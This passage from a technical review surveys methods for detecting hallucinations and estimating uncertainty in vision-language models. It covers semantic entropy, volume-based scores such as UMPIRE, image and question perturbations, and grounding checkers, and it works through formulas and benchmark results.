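where $w_k$ is the group's share of the answers and *d* is a distance. Suppose six answers say "pouch", three say "bag" and one says "car". If "pouch" and "bag" are 0.1 apart and "car" is 0.9 from both, the score is 0.198. If all three were 0.9 apart, it would be 0.486. This also makes one kind of grouping error less harmful, since wrongly splitting two paraphrases adds only the small distance between them. Wrongly merging two meanings still hides the disagreement.

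On the A-OKVQA benchmark, grouping answers first and then measuring distance scored 0.711, 0.745 and 0.762 on three vision-language models, compared with 0.702, 0.732 and 0.747 for semantic entropy. Both sets of scores come from ordinary sampling with unaltered images. The methods that compare individual answers did no better than semantic entropy overall. The table averages the AUROCs that Ta and colleagues report.

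| Score | A-OKVQA, five models | OKVQA, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.715 | 0.734 |
| Nearest-neighbour entropy | 0.717 | 0.707 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.714 | 0.703 |

The gain depends a lot on how similarity is measured. For Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, nearest-neighbour entropy scored 0.651 when a sentence-embedding model measured similarity and 0.744 when a language-inference model did. Shi and colleagues' version, based on word overlap, did worse than discrete semantic entropy for all 13 models on both MM-Vet-V2 and VQA-RAD.

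Counting meanings can also work well if the count allows for meanings missing from the sample. McCabe and colleagues divide the number of observed meanings by the sample's estimated coverage, so a 6-3-1 split, with a coverage of 0.9, gives 3 / 0.9 = 3.33. They take the larger of this number and an estimate based on graded entailment probabilities. When they ranked ten methods on text questions, nearest-neighbour entropy came sixth, and two estimates of the number of meanings outranked all but one of the other methods that need only the model's text. But their preferred count uses graded similarities, so this result doesn't show that similarity is useless.

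### Answers as a volume

A model already represents each answer internally as an embedding, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. Answers with related meanings tend to have embeddings that point in similar directions, so a score can use the embeddings instead of a language-inference model.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) proposed such a score, Eigenscore, in *INSIDE*. They compute the covariance matrix of the embeddings of ten sampled answers and average the logarithms of its eigenvalues. If the embeddings followed a Gaussian distribution, this would measure their differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous quantities. Ten points in thousands of dimensions are too few to establish that they do, so the link to entropy is better read as a motivation for the score than as a derivation of it. Eigenscore beat the other scores tested on three of four text datasets. On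 the fourth, TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, a score based on token probabilities did best.

UMPIRE, the method of Lau and colleagues, combines a similar measure of spread with the probabilities of the answers. It samples *k* answers, takes the model's last-layer embedding at the end of each, and scales every embedding to length 1. The matrix *G* contains the cosine between each pair, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The determinant of *G* is the square of the volume that the *k* vectors span, and the first part of the score is

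$$U = \frac{1}{2k}\log\det(G + \varepsilon I)$$

where ε is a small constant and *I* is the identity matrix.

With two answers, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If their cosine is *c* and we ignore ε, the determinant is 1 − *c*², so

$$U = \tfrac{1}{4}\ln(1 - c^2)$$

A cosine of 0.9 gives −0.415, and a cosine of 0.1 gives −0.003. Less negative values therefore mean more spread.

If the two answers are identical, the area is zero and its logarithm is undefined, so the formula needs ε. With ε = 0.001, *U* is −1.55, and with ε = 10⁻⁸ it is −4.43. In both cases, going from identical answers to a cosine of 0.9 changes *U* more than going from 0.9 to 0.1. Short answers often repeat word for word, and identical answers have identical embeddings, so *U* depends heavily on how many different strings appear in the sample. Two paraphrases count as different strings, so the objection about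 wording applies here too. The question-answering tests reduce this problem by asking the model for a word or a phrase.

### Adding the probabilities

The second part of UMPIRE uses $p_i$, the probability that the model gave to the whole of answer *i*. Lau and colleagues call 1 − $p_i$ the answer's incoherence and lengthen its vector by a factor of $e^{\alpha(1-p_i)}$. Improbable answers therefore enlarge the volume. Lengthening vectors multiplies the volume, and the logarithm turns the multiplication into addition, so the full score is

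$$V = U + \alpha Q, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1 - p_i)$$

The weight α comes from a set of questions without answers and makes the typical sizes of the two parts similar.

*Q* estimates quadratic entropy, $1 - \sum_y P(y \mid x)^2$, which is the probability that two independently sampled answers differ. Answers appear in the sample in proportion to their probability, so averaging 1 − *p* over the sampled answers estimates $\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,(1 - P(y \mid x))$, which is the same quantity. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the quadratic entropy is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.54.

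Quadratic entropy treats each exact wording as a separate answer. If the meaning with probability 0.6 is split between two wordings with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the entropy rises to 0.70 although the meanings are unchanged, so a high value may only reflect paraphrase. Merging wordings that share a meaning can only lower the entropy, so if it is 0.1 before merging, a single meaning must have at least 90% of the probability.

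One advantage over ordinary entropy is that rare answers can't dominate the average. An answer with probability 0.0001 contributes 9.2 to an average of −ln *p*, but less than 1 to an average of 1 − *p*. For long answers, though, every *p* is close to zero, so *Q* is close to one whatever the question. Lau and colleagues therefore use length-normalised probabilities for long answers, but *Q* then no longer estimates quadratic entropy. On two sets of visual reasoning problems with outputs averaging 1,740 tokens, this version reached AUROCs of 0.745 and 0.740, compared with 0.719 and 0.659 for semantic entropy.

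Two examples show how *U* and *Q* can make up for each other's failures. A model wrongly answered "10" to a counting question, and its other samples included 6, 7 and 8. The embeddings of these numbers lie close together, so *U* was low, but the model gave none of them much probability, so *Q* was high. In the other example, the model read a "No Littering" sign as being about parking and gave that answer a high probability, so *Q* was low. Samples such as "Dump" and "Truck" were far apart, so *U* was high. The counting example also shows a problem with relying on distance alone, because 6 and 7 are close in meaning but at most one of them can be right.

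### How much each part contributes

Lau and colleagues tested UMPIRE on five sets of questions about images, two about audio and one about video, with 50 samples per question. The averages over all eight were:

| Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.787 | 0.214 |
| Eigenscore | 0.807 | 0.232 |
| UMPIRE | 0.818 | 0.075 |

UMPIRE's lead in AUROC over semantic entropy was largest on the video questions (0.812 against 0.731). On images, the averages were 0.804 and 0.773. On the two audio sets, the scores were almost equal (0.895 against 0.891, and 0.812 against 0.810).

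The gap in ECE is partly due to rescaling the scores without labelled examples, which worked poorly for semantic entropy. With a correction fitted to labelled image questions, semantic entropy's average ECE on images fell from 0.194 to 0.036, close to UMPIRE's 0.029. UMPIRE's better calibration therefore matters most to developers who have no labelled examples.

The probabilities alone were enough to produce the gain in AUROC. Across the same eight datasets, *U* alone averaged 0.797, *Q* alone 0.813 and the full score 0.812, so adding the volume to the probabilities did not improve the ranking of errors on average. It did improve calibration, lowering the average ECE from 0.071 for *Q* to 0.062 for the full score, although *Q* alone had the lower ECE on three of the eight datasets.

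UMPIRE also works with few samples. On three sets of image questions, its average AUROC was 0.772 with two samples and 0.795 with five, taking a total of 0.55 and 1.01 seconds per question. The best single-run measure averaged 0.602 and took 0.24 seconds. This comparison may overstate the advantage of sampling, because average token entropy from a single run scored 0.580 on OKVQA with LLaVA-1.5, well below the 0.729 that Ta and colleagues found with LLaVA-NeXT.

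Once the model has produced its answers, UMPIRE takes less than a thousandth of a second to compute, compared with about nine seconds for semantic entropy. The difference depends on the number of samples because semantic entropy compares pairs of answers. Fifty answers form 1,225 pairs, while ten form 45. Ta and colleagues, who draw ten answers, report 0.34 seconds for the same step.

### Scoring a closed model through an open one

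To apply UMPIRE to a closed model, Lau and colleagues feed the closed model's answers, along with the image and question, into a small open model and use the open model's embeddings and probabilities. With LLaVA-1.5-13B as the open model, UMPIRE detected GPT-4o's errors on 3,000 VQAv2 questions with an AUROC of 0.890.

After the substitution, *Q* instead estimates the probability that an answer from the closed model and an answer from the proxy would differ. A strong model may be certain and right about an answer to which the proxy assigns a low probability, and *Q* will still be high.

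The researchers tested the effect of using a proxy by scoring the answers of LLaVA-1.5-13B with six other open models. The model's own embeddings and probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.876, and the proxies gave between 0.840 and 0.875. *U* stayed between 0.859 and 0.863 across the proxies, but *Q* ranged from 0.724 to 0.875. For four of the six proxies, the full score ranked errors worse than *U* alone. Calibration suffered more. Without labelled examples, the ECE rose from 0.026 to as much as 0.206. A user of a closed model who doesn't know how closely the proxy matches it might therefore do better to leave *Q* out.

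### Does the score use the image?

The image can affect UMPIRE's score only through the embeddings and probabilities, which the model computes from the image, question and answer together, because UMPIRE never compares an answer with the image directly. To test whether the image does affect the score, Lau and colleagues kept the sampled answers fixed and recomputed the scores after adding noise to the image, replacing it with a black one or removing it. UMPIRE's AUROC fell with the noisy image and fell further with the black image or none, while Eigenscore's AUROC barely changed. The image therefore helps UMPIRE rank errors, probably mainly through the probabilities.

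But a probability can depend on the image without reflecting what the image shows. A model that mistakes a shadow for a dog will give "dog" a higher probability with the photograph than without it. If it repeats that answer in every sample, both *U* and *Q* will be low, a limitation that Lau and colleagues acknowledge.

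## What do changes to the image or the question reveal that repeated sampling misses?

Before a vision-language model produces any words, it turns the image into a series of embeddings called visual tokens. This step normally involves no randomness, so every sample starts from the same visual tokens, and the temperature affects only the words that follow. If the model has mistaken a shadow for a dog, every sample may mention a dog. To learn how easily the model's interpretation changes, a researcher has to make a small change to the input, called a perturbation, and run the model again.

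Suppose the researcher makes *M* altered copies of the input, $x_1$ to $x_M$, and draws answers from all of them. The answers then come from the average distribution $q(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m P(y \mid x_m)$, whose entropy splits into two parts:

$$H(q) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x_m)\bigr) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m D_{KL}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x_m)\,\|\,q\bigr)$$

The first part is the average spread of answers within each copy. The second part measures how much the answers differ between copies, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. If five copies always give "pouch" and five always give "bag", the first part is zero and the second is ln 2 ≈ 0.693, all of which resampling a single copy would miss.

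### Confident readings of ambiguous images

Ta and colleagues looked for this effect in real errors. They used the adversarial images in VILP, a benchmark whose questions suggest one answer while the picture shows another, and kept only the questions that Qwen2.5-VL answered wrongly. To measure how definite the model's reading of an image was, they took the part of the model that normally converts embeddings into word probabilities and applied it to the visual tokens from the last layer. This gave each token a distribution over the vocabulary, and they averaged the entropies of these distributions. They called the fifth of images with the lowest average entropy "visually confident" and the fifth with the highest "visually uncertain".

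Because every answer was wrong, a good uncertainty score would be high in both groups. Under ordinary sampling, semantic entropy was high only in the visually uncertain group. Adding noise to the images raised it in the visually confident group too.

The average rise in entropy was small. It was 0.163 for Qwen2.5-VL on VILP and between 0.075 and 0.094 for the other three combinations of model and dataset, and one of those three results was not statistically significant. If these figures are in nats, one different answer among ten otherwise identical ones gives an entropy of 0.325, so a rise of 0.163 would result if half the questions went from no different answers to one. For many of the errors, the model probably still gave the same wrong answer every time.

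The entropy of the visual tokens is also a rough measure, since training usually gives the model no word to predict at those positions. The split doesn't prove that confident visual tokens cause the agreement, because some other property of the image could produce both.

### Adding noise to the image

Ta and colleagues built a method called visual semantic entropy on this finding. It makes ten copies of the image, adds random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to every pixel, and samples one answer per copy at temperature 1, keeping the question the same. It then groups the answers and applies the prototype score *u* from the previous section, which adds up the distances between meanings, weighted by their shares of the answers.

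For the original image of the bag, all the answers were "pouch", so *u* = 0. Suppose the noisy copies produce six "pouch", three "bag" and one "pocket", with a distance of 0.1 between "pouch" and "bag" and 0.3 between "pocket" and each of the others. The sum counts each pair twice, so

$$u = 2\,(0.6 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.3) = 0.09$$

Semantic entropy would rise from 0 to 0.898, so the noise exposes the model's uncertainty about the bag. But the distances then discount most of that uncertainty because the answers are so similar.

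Ta and colleagues also tested the noise and the prototype score separately on A-OKVQA. The figures are AUROCs.

| Score and images | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma3 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, original image | 0.702 | 0.732 | 0.747 |
| Semantic entropy, noisy copies | 0.761 | 0.775 | 0.788 |
| Prototype score, original image | 0.711 | 0.745 | 0.762 |
| Prototype score, noisy copies | 0.783 | 0.778 | 0.798 |

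Adding noise to the images improved semantic entropy by an average of 0.048. Switching to the prototype score on the same noisy copies added only 0.012. A developer who already uses semantic entropy could therefore get most of the benefit by adding noise, without drawing more samples.

Across all five models on A-OKVQA, visual semantic entropy averaged 0.775, compared with 0.715 for semantic entropy on the original images. The improvement was less even on adversarial images. On VLM-are-biased, a set of 458 questions with misleading pictures that invite a memorised answer, visual semantic entropy scored 0.826 for Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 0.728 for semantic entropy. For Gemma3, it scored 0.776, compared with 0.700. On VILP, it scored 0.650 compared with 0.535 for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 0.665 compared with 0.660 for Gemma3.

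An AUROC of 0.650 means that in about a third of pairs, the wrong answer looks more certain than the right one. Noise evidently exposes only some of the errors on VILP, even though Ta and colleagues first used that dataset to show that noise brings out hidden variety in a model's answers. One likely reason is that the questions suggest the wrong answer. For example, a model that strongly associates bananas with yellow is unlikely to change its answer when the photograph is grainy.

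### Rewording the question as well

*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) changes the image and the question together. The method blurs the image to five degrees and has a small language model reword the question five times, at rising temperatures. It pairs the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest, then draws one answer for each pair and computes the semantic entropy of the five answers. It flags the model's original answer as a likely error if the entropy is above 1. With natural logarithms, a 3-1-1 split of the answers by meaning has an entropy of 0.950 and a 2-2-1 split 1.055, so the method would flag an answer only when no meaning had a majority.

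On the 218 questions of MM-Vet, these flags were right 71.8% of the time on average over ten models, compared with 65.3% for semantic entropy on unchanged inputs. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, the improvement ranged from 0.3 to 13.9 percentage points. These accuracies are harder to interpret than AUROC, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right as often as the model itself.

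For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, Zhang and colleagues measured an accuracy of 72.5% with no changes, 74.3% with rewording alone, 77.1% with blur alone and 82.1% with both. But the last figure depended heavily on the settings. It fell to 74.3% when they narrowed the range of blur radii from 0.6–1.4 pixels to 0.6–1.0, and to 73.4% when they used a larger language model for the rewording. They compared these settings on the same 218 questions as the main result, where a difference of eight percentage points is about 17 questions, so the 82.1% is probably due in part to the choice of settings. When Ta and colleagues ran VL-Uncertainty on A-OKVQA, its average AUROC was 0.715, the same as for semantic entropy.

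Ta and colleagues suspected that rewording the question obscures what the image changes reveal. To test this, they paired each of *L* rewordings with each of *M* noisy images, collected an answer for each pair, and grouped the answers by meaning. A group's text purity is the share of its answers that come from its most common rewording, and its image purity is the share from its most common noisy image. They averaged both purities over the groups, weighted by group size.

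Take a grid of four rewordings and four images. If two of the rewordings always produce "pouch" and the other two always produce "bag", each group has eight answers. Four of the eight come from any one of its rewordings but only two from any one image, so text purity is 50% and image purity is 25%. On VILP, text purity was higher for every model:

| Model | Text purity | Image purity |
|---|---|---|
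| Qwen2.5-VL | 54.3% | 38.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 54.1% | 43.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 47.8% | 40.2% |
| Gemma3 | 37.4% | 34.6% |

This suggests that rewording causes most of the variation when both inputs change, although for Gemma3 the difference is slight. The comparison is fair only if there were as many rewordings as images, and Ta and colleagues don't give the size of their grid. With four rewordings and eight images, a model that gave the same answer every time would have a text purity of 25% and an image purity of 12.5%, even though neither change had any effect.

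The rewordings also changed the inputs more than the noise did. In a joint embedding space for images and text, rewording moved the inputs from A-OKVQA by an average distance of 0.056, while noise moved them by 0.012, so we would expect rewording to cause more variation.

Variation caused by wording may still help to find errors, because a model whose answer depends on how someone phrases the question may well be wrong. The purity analysis doesn't test this, since it measures only where variation comes from. In the LLaVA-1.5 results, rewording the question helped a little, but blurring the image helped more.

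### Sound, video and point clouds

*Uncertainty-o* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to audio, video and point clouds, which represent a 3D shape as a set of points. The researchers changed the volume or pitch of a recording, dropped frames from a video and removed or jittered points in a cloud. They again went from mild changes to strong ones and altered all the inputs at once. If the model's output isn't text, a second model describes each output in words. The method then groups the texts by meaning, computes their entropy and divides it by the largest value possible for that number of samples.

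The table averages the AUROCs over three datasets for each type of input. All these tasks produce text.

| Input | Semantic entropy | Uncertainty-o |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.622 | 0.657 |
| Video | 0.526 | 0.584 |
| Audio | 0.566 | 0.675 |
| Point clouds | 0.525 | 0.613 |

Changing the input improved the uncertainty scores in every case, most of all for audio. But ordinary semantic entropy was close to chance for video and point clouds, and even the improved scores there would often rank a right answer as less certain than a wrong one. For generated images, video, sound and point clouds, the AUROCs ranged from 0.511 to 0.611. These may be low partly because a difference between two outputs is lost when the describing model leaves it out of both descriptions.

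The theoretical argument for the method is weak. Zhang and colleagues state that the distance between answers to two altered prompts is proportional to the square root of the variance of the model's parameters. But the model has only one set of parameters during the test, so differences between answers show its sensitivity to the input. These differences could also indicate what the model hasn't learned, but that would need separate evidence.

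The choice of changes is also debatable. Uncertainty-o treats rotating images and swapping words as changes that should preserve meaning, while VL-Uncertainty classed both as changes that alter it. Cutting a segment from a video can also remove the event the question is about.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model that answers "yes" to every question about position will give the same answer however much the image is blurred or the question reworded, so stability alone is no help in measuring its uncertainty. *FESTA* (Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy, 2025) therefore used two kinds of edit. If the question is whether the cat is to the left of the car, turning the image grey or paraphrasing the question should leave the answer unchanged, while replacing "left" with "right" should reverse it.

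Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's original answer. If $q_E$ is the share of answers that still equal $\hat{y}$ after edits of the first kind, and $q_C$ is the share that still equal it after edits of the second kind, the score is

$$U = -\ln q_E - \ln(1 - q_C)$$

A model that keeps its answer after every harmless edit and after 90% of the reversals scores 0 + 2.303 = 2.303. A model that keeps its answer after 95% of harmless edits and 5% of reversals scores 0.051 + 0.051 = 0.103. Repeated sampling without these changes could still give the first model an entropy of zero.

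Bhattacharya and colleagues tested five vision-language models on two-choice questions about where objects are, 143 from the BLINK benchmark and 100 from VSR. The score's average AUROC was 0.86 on BLINK and 0.88 on VSR, compared with 0.68 and 0.58 for the entropy of ordinary samples, which is the same as semantic entropy for multiple-choice questions. On questions about sounds in a recording, the score averaged 0.89 for their order, 0.77 for their duration and 0.77 for their number, compared with 0.63, 0.57 and 0.48 for entropy.

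These are large improvements, but the test sets are small. Qwen2.5-VL answered 95 of the 100 VSR questions correctly, so the AUROC of 0.92 on that set depends on how the score ranked five errors.

The formula mattered as well as the edits. When the researchers replaced the formula with ordinary entropy on the edited inputs, the average AUROC on BLINK fell from 0.86 to 0.68. This makes sense because entropy is low both when the model always changes its answer to a reversed question, as it should, and when it never does.

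The full method needs 112 extra answers per question, but eight were nearly as good on BLINK, averaging 0.84. A bigger practical obstacle is that someone has to know how each edit affects the right answer. Shortening a sound doesn't change which sound came first, but it can change which one lasted longest. Bhattacharya and colleagues partly automated their edits, with some human supervision, and tested only multiple-choice questions.

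A model can respond to edits as expected and still be wrong. Suppose the cat is on the left but the model places it on the right. It answers no when asked whether the cat is on the left and yes when asked whether it is on the right. Both answers are wrong, but the model passes the test because its answer changed with the question.

### Medical images and the opposite use of distortion

A blur that is harmless in a photograph of a cat could erase a hairline fracture from an X-ray. *Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy for Hallucination Detection in Medical Visual Question Answering* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes VASE, a score that uses both weak and strong changes to the image. The weak changes are meant to preserve whatever a doctor would need to see. The strong ones are used for comparison, because an answer that is just as likely when the scan is badly distorted probably came from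 the wording of the question and not from the scan.

If *s* is the distribution over meanings for the intact or weakly changed image and *s*′ is the distribution for the distorted one, the score is

$$\mathrm{VASE} = H\bigl(\mathrm{softmax}(s + \alpha(s - s'))\bigr)$$

Softmax converts a list of numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each number and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. α is usually 1. Meanings gain weight if distorting the image lowers their probability and lose weight if it raises it.

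Visual semantic entropy counts a changed answer as uncertainty, whereas VASE can count it as evidence that the model was using the image. Both interpretations are reasonable if the changes to the input differ enough in strength, since a well-supported answer should stay the same under faint noise but change when the evidence for it is removed. For changes of medium strength, it is unclear which interpretation should apply.

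Suppose all the answers to the clean image name one finding. Under the VASE formula, the first answer to the distorted image that names a second finding raises the score sharply, but, oddly, each further one lowers it. With ten answers to the distorted image, VASE is 0 if none names the second finding, 0.54 if one does, 0.37 if five do, and 0.19 if all ten do.

*HEDGE* compared VASE with semantic entropy under the same protocol, using three vision-language models, 451 radiology questions and 500 questions about images of the digestive tract. It varied the limit on answer length, how answers were grouped and whether the grouping step included the question. VASE had the higher AUROC in 70 of the 96 combinations, but its average lead was 0.013, within the 0.01 to 0.02 range that *HEDGE* treats as possible noise. For LLaVA-Med, a model trained on medical images, semantic entropy did better in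 14 of the 16 combinations that grouped answers by entailment.

VASE is most useful when there are very few samples. With a single answer, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is 0.50. VASE can compare one answer to the clean image with one to a distorted copy, and these can differ. For Qwen2.5-VL on the radiology questions, its AUROC was then 0.59 to 0.75, depending on the prompt and the grouping. The advantage can disappear with more samples. When the prompt asked for the shortest answers and *HEDGE* grouped them by their embeddings, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 with ten samples. VASE scored 0.75, although it used ten more answers from distorted images.

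*VIHD* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's internal processing of the image instead of the image itself. The method finds the consecutive half of the model's layers that gives the most weight, or attention, to the visual tokens. As the model produces each word, the method hides the 10% of visual tokens with the highest attention in those layers. It draws ten answers this way and ten normally, and compares the two distributions. It averages them if they are nearly the same, and otherwise subtracts one from the other as VASE does. The score is the entropy of the result. The method requires access to the model's internals.

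On the radiology questions of VQA-RAD, which *HEDGE* also used, the method had an AUROC of 0.782 with the medical model Hulu-4B, compared with 0.662 for VASE. Hiding the tokens with the most attention beat hiding random ones by 0.074.

Semantic entropy scored 0.495 in this test, about chance. In the ten-sample comparison in *HEDGE*, it never fell below 0.61 on the same dataset. The two studies used different models and different ways of labelling errors, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large makes it hard to know how much of the improvement would remain against a stronger baseline. RadFlag, which measures how often the sampled answers differ in meaning from the model's main answer, scored exactly 0.500 with Hulu-4B on all three datasets. A score that never varies would give that result. The model's samples may have hardly varied, which would be an extreme case of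 the problem Ta and colleagues describe, or something in the setup may have hidden the variation.

### Does a fragile answer mean a wrong one?

All these methods assume we know how a change affects the correct answer. Turning a photograph grey doesn't affect where the cat is, but it makes the colour of the car unanswerable. If the model then changes its answer about the colour, we learn nothing about whether the first answer was right. No single level of noise or blur is safe for every question, because the relevant detail may fill the picture or occupy only a few pixels.

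The experiments don't establish how strongly to alter the image. Chen and colleagues found that hiding 5% of the visual tokens had too little effect and that hiding more than 25% destroyed too much of the image's meaning. Ta and colleagues tried noise with standard deviations from 20 to 500 and got the best AUROC at 20, the weakest level tested, so even weaker noise might work better.

Surprisingly, stronger noise reduced the AUROC only slightly. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so noise with a standard deviation of 500 would turn most pixels fully dark or fully bright, and a person would see little of the original. If the score still works fairly well with that much noise, it can't be measuring only the ambiguity of the picture. It may also reflect how strongly the question alone suggests an answer.

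Another of their tests supports the same conclusion. Using Qwen2.5-VL on A-OKVQA, they added noise inside the regions containing the objects named in the question and answer, outside those regions, or everywhere. The AUROC was 0.791 with noise inside the regions, 0.752 with noise outside them and 0.783 with noise everywhere. Ta and colleagues conclude that the score reflects the ambiguity of the relevant objects. But the prototype score reached 0.711 without any noise, so noise outside the regions alone produced more than half of the improvement. This may be partly because context matters, since a kitchen helps to identify a kettle, and partly because uncertain answers change when anything in the image changes.

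Ta and colleagues show that the uncertainty score can fail in both directions. In one example, the model gave the same wrong answer across the noisy copies. In the other, it gave the right answer to a highly ambiguous picture, but the score was high. They suggest that the model was right largely by chance, in which case the high score was reasonable even though AUROC counts it as a mistake. But a correct answer can also be fragile when the model isn't guessing. For example, a model may correctly read a distant road sign that is only just legible, but fail to read it once the image is blurred.

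## How can an answer be checked against the image it describes?

Padhi and colleagues showed an MRI scan of a brain to the medical model LLaVA-Med, and its sampled answers kept naming the lung and the spinal cord. They checked by hand 75 cases from Slake, a set of questions about medical scans, and found consistently wrong answers in 25 of them. A score based on how much the answers vary would rate those answers as safe. The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, so some of the answers might have varied at 1.

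But the brain scan contains evidence against the answer "lung". Padhi and colleagues used BiomedParse, a model that outlines body parts in medical images, to search the scan for a lung. It failed to find one and returned zero confidence, whereas it found the lung in a chest X-ray with 100% confidence. The researchers therefore used grounding models such as BiomedParse to correct confidence scores based on agreement among sampled answers.

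### Three kinds of checker

The simplest checker measures the similarity between the image and the text. CLIP, a widely used example, uses one network to turn images into embeddings and another to do the same for text. Its developers trained the two together on images and their captions, so that matching pairs have embeddings pointing in similar directions. The score is based on the cosine between the image's embedding and the answer's. BiomedCLIP is a version for medical images. Each embedding summarises a whole image or a whole sentence, so the score tends to depend more on which things the text mentions than on how it relates them.

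An answer can be checked by running a detection or segmentation model on the image to find whatever the answer names. GroundedSAM, which Padhi and colleagues used on everyday photographs, draws a box around the best match for a phrase and then outlines the object inside it. Its confidence in the match is the score. A user can see where the supposed evidence is, but the method works only for things that occupy a region of the image.

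The third kind of checker is a second vision-language model. Padhi and colleagues gave it the image and each sampled answer, and asked it to reply "Yes", "No" or "Not sure". They counted "Yes" as 1 and the other two replies as 0, then averaged over the 20 sampled answers. This checker can try to check any claim put into words, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers.

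| Claim | Image-text similarity | Detection or segmentation | Second vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a dog | Usually | Yes, with a location | Usually |
| There are three dogs | Poorly | Only if someone counts the boxes | Sometimes |
| The dog is left of the cat | Poorly | Only if someone compares the boxes | Sometimes |
| There is no dog | Poorly, since the text still mentions a dog | No, since a correct answer leaves nothing to find | Usually |
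| This breed comes from Wales | Only if training captions made the link | No | Only if it knows the fact |

The checker also needs a complete claim, but the prompt that Padhi and colleagues used contains the answer without the question. One of their example questions is whether most of the people are wearing hats, and the reference answer is "no". If the model replies only "no", the checker has no claim to compare with the picture. Rewriting the question and answer as one sentence would avoid this.

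### How often do checkers accept false descriptions?

*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda et al., 2026) contains about 104,000 human-labeled sentences from image captions written by vision-language models. About 16,800 of the sentences are false. Other models then rated how well each sentence matched its image. Two image-text similarity models, BLIP and TripletCLIP, had average AUROCs of 0.526 and 0.520, close to chance. TripletCLIP did no better than BLIP, although its developers trained it specifically to recognize how the parts of a sentence fit together.

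Vision-language models did better. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.798 and GPT-5 averaged 0.779, while most open models scored between 0.53 and 0.72. The models did worst on the number of objects and the direction an object faces. When Saito and colleagues told four vision-language models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark it, the best one located only about 24% of the false segments.

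Better captioning models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to detect. As a checker, GPT-5 scored 0.854 on captions by ShareGPT, an older and weaker model, and 0.604 on captions by Gemini 3 Pro. A checker that works well now may therefore do worse after an upgrade to a more accurate captioning model.

Checkers also tend to favour captions they generated themselves. GPT-4o had an AUROC of 0.582 on its own captions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was about as good overall, scored 0.655 on them. Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.542 on its own captions, but no model scored above 0.622 on those, so self-preference probably explains only part of its low score.

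One reason for such failures may be that false sentences often sound more natural than true ones. When Saito and colleagues paired each sentence with a random image, Llama 4 gave false sentences a higher probability on average. The captioning models presumably made many of these errors by writing what usually appears in such scenes, and a checker trained on similar text will rate the same things as plausible. Averaging the ratings of two different models often helped. Llama 4 and GPT-5-mini together reached 0.860 on ShareGPT's captions, compared with 0.815 for the better of the two.

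AUROC doesn't measure how many false claims a checker accepts when it must answer yes or no. *Visual Sanad* (2026) measured this for images containing false citations of the Qur'an. In a test on 600 images where the error involved a nearby verse, GPT-5.5 accepted none, GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 10.5%, GPT-4o 17.7%, Qwen3-VL-32B 61.2% and Gemma 4 12B 99.3%. A checker has to know the text to recognise a wrong citation, so examining the image more closely doesn't help. Across all three kinds of false citation in the study, the open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters accepted at least 78%. The vision-language models that Padhi and colleagues used as checkers were about that size or smaller, though most of the answers they checked needed less specialised knowledge.

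A checker may also agree with a claim simply because it was shown the claim. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports this problem with a vision model that judged claims about video frames. In the next design, the vision model described the frame without being shown the claim, and a small language model judged whether the description supported the claim. The language model rejected all 40 claims, including some that matched the description almost word for word. When the researchers reworded the prompt, it swung between rejecting everything and accepting everything. A better judge would solve that problem, but a description written without access to the claim may still omit the detail needed to check it.

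### Turning the check into a confidence

Padhi and colleagues combine the checker's confidence with the original one:

$$\mathrm{Conf} = \mathrm{Conf}_{\text{baseline}} \times \mathrm{Conf}_{GM}^{\,1/T} + C$$

Here $\mathrm{Conf}_{\text{baseline}}$ comes from agreement among the sampled answers, and $\mathrm{Conf}_{GM}$ is the grounding model's average confidence in those answers. *T* controls how much the grounding model's confidence counts, and *C* offsets the drop from multiplying two numbers below one. Suppose the baseline confidence is 0.9 but the grounding model's is only 0.25. With *T* = 2, the 0.25 becomes √0.25 = 0.5, and the result is 0.45 + *C*. With *T* = 0.5, it becomes 0.25² = 0.0625, and the result is about 0.056 + *C*. When *T* is very large, the grounding model's factor approaches 1 and has almost no effect on the result.

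A checker that accepts every answer or rejects every answer does not help to tell right answers from wrong ones. If it accepts every answer, its factor is always 1 and the score is the baseline plus *C*. If it rejects every answer, the score is *C* for every question.

We have to fit both *T* and *C* on questions with known answers. Padhi and colleagues fitted them on 20% of their questions, tested on the other 80%, and averaged the results over five random splits. On VQAv2, the fitted *C* was usually 0.5. With that value, two confidences of 0.9 give a result above 1 for any *T* above about 0.18, so the formula needs a cap before we can read the result as a probability.

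The researchers applied the formula to four scores based on agreement among samples. For comparison, they fitted a version without a checker, which raises the baseline confidence to the power 1/*T*. The table gives the ECE in each case.

| Baseline score | Uncorrected | Rescaled, no checker | With a checker, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **VQAv2, four checkers** | | | |
| Semantic entropy | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.029–0.073 |
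| Word overlap between answers | 0.169 | 0.081 | 0.045–0.061 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.445 | 0.190 | 0.096–0.119 |
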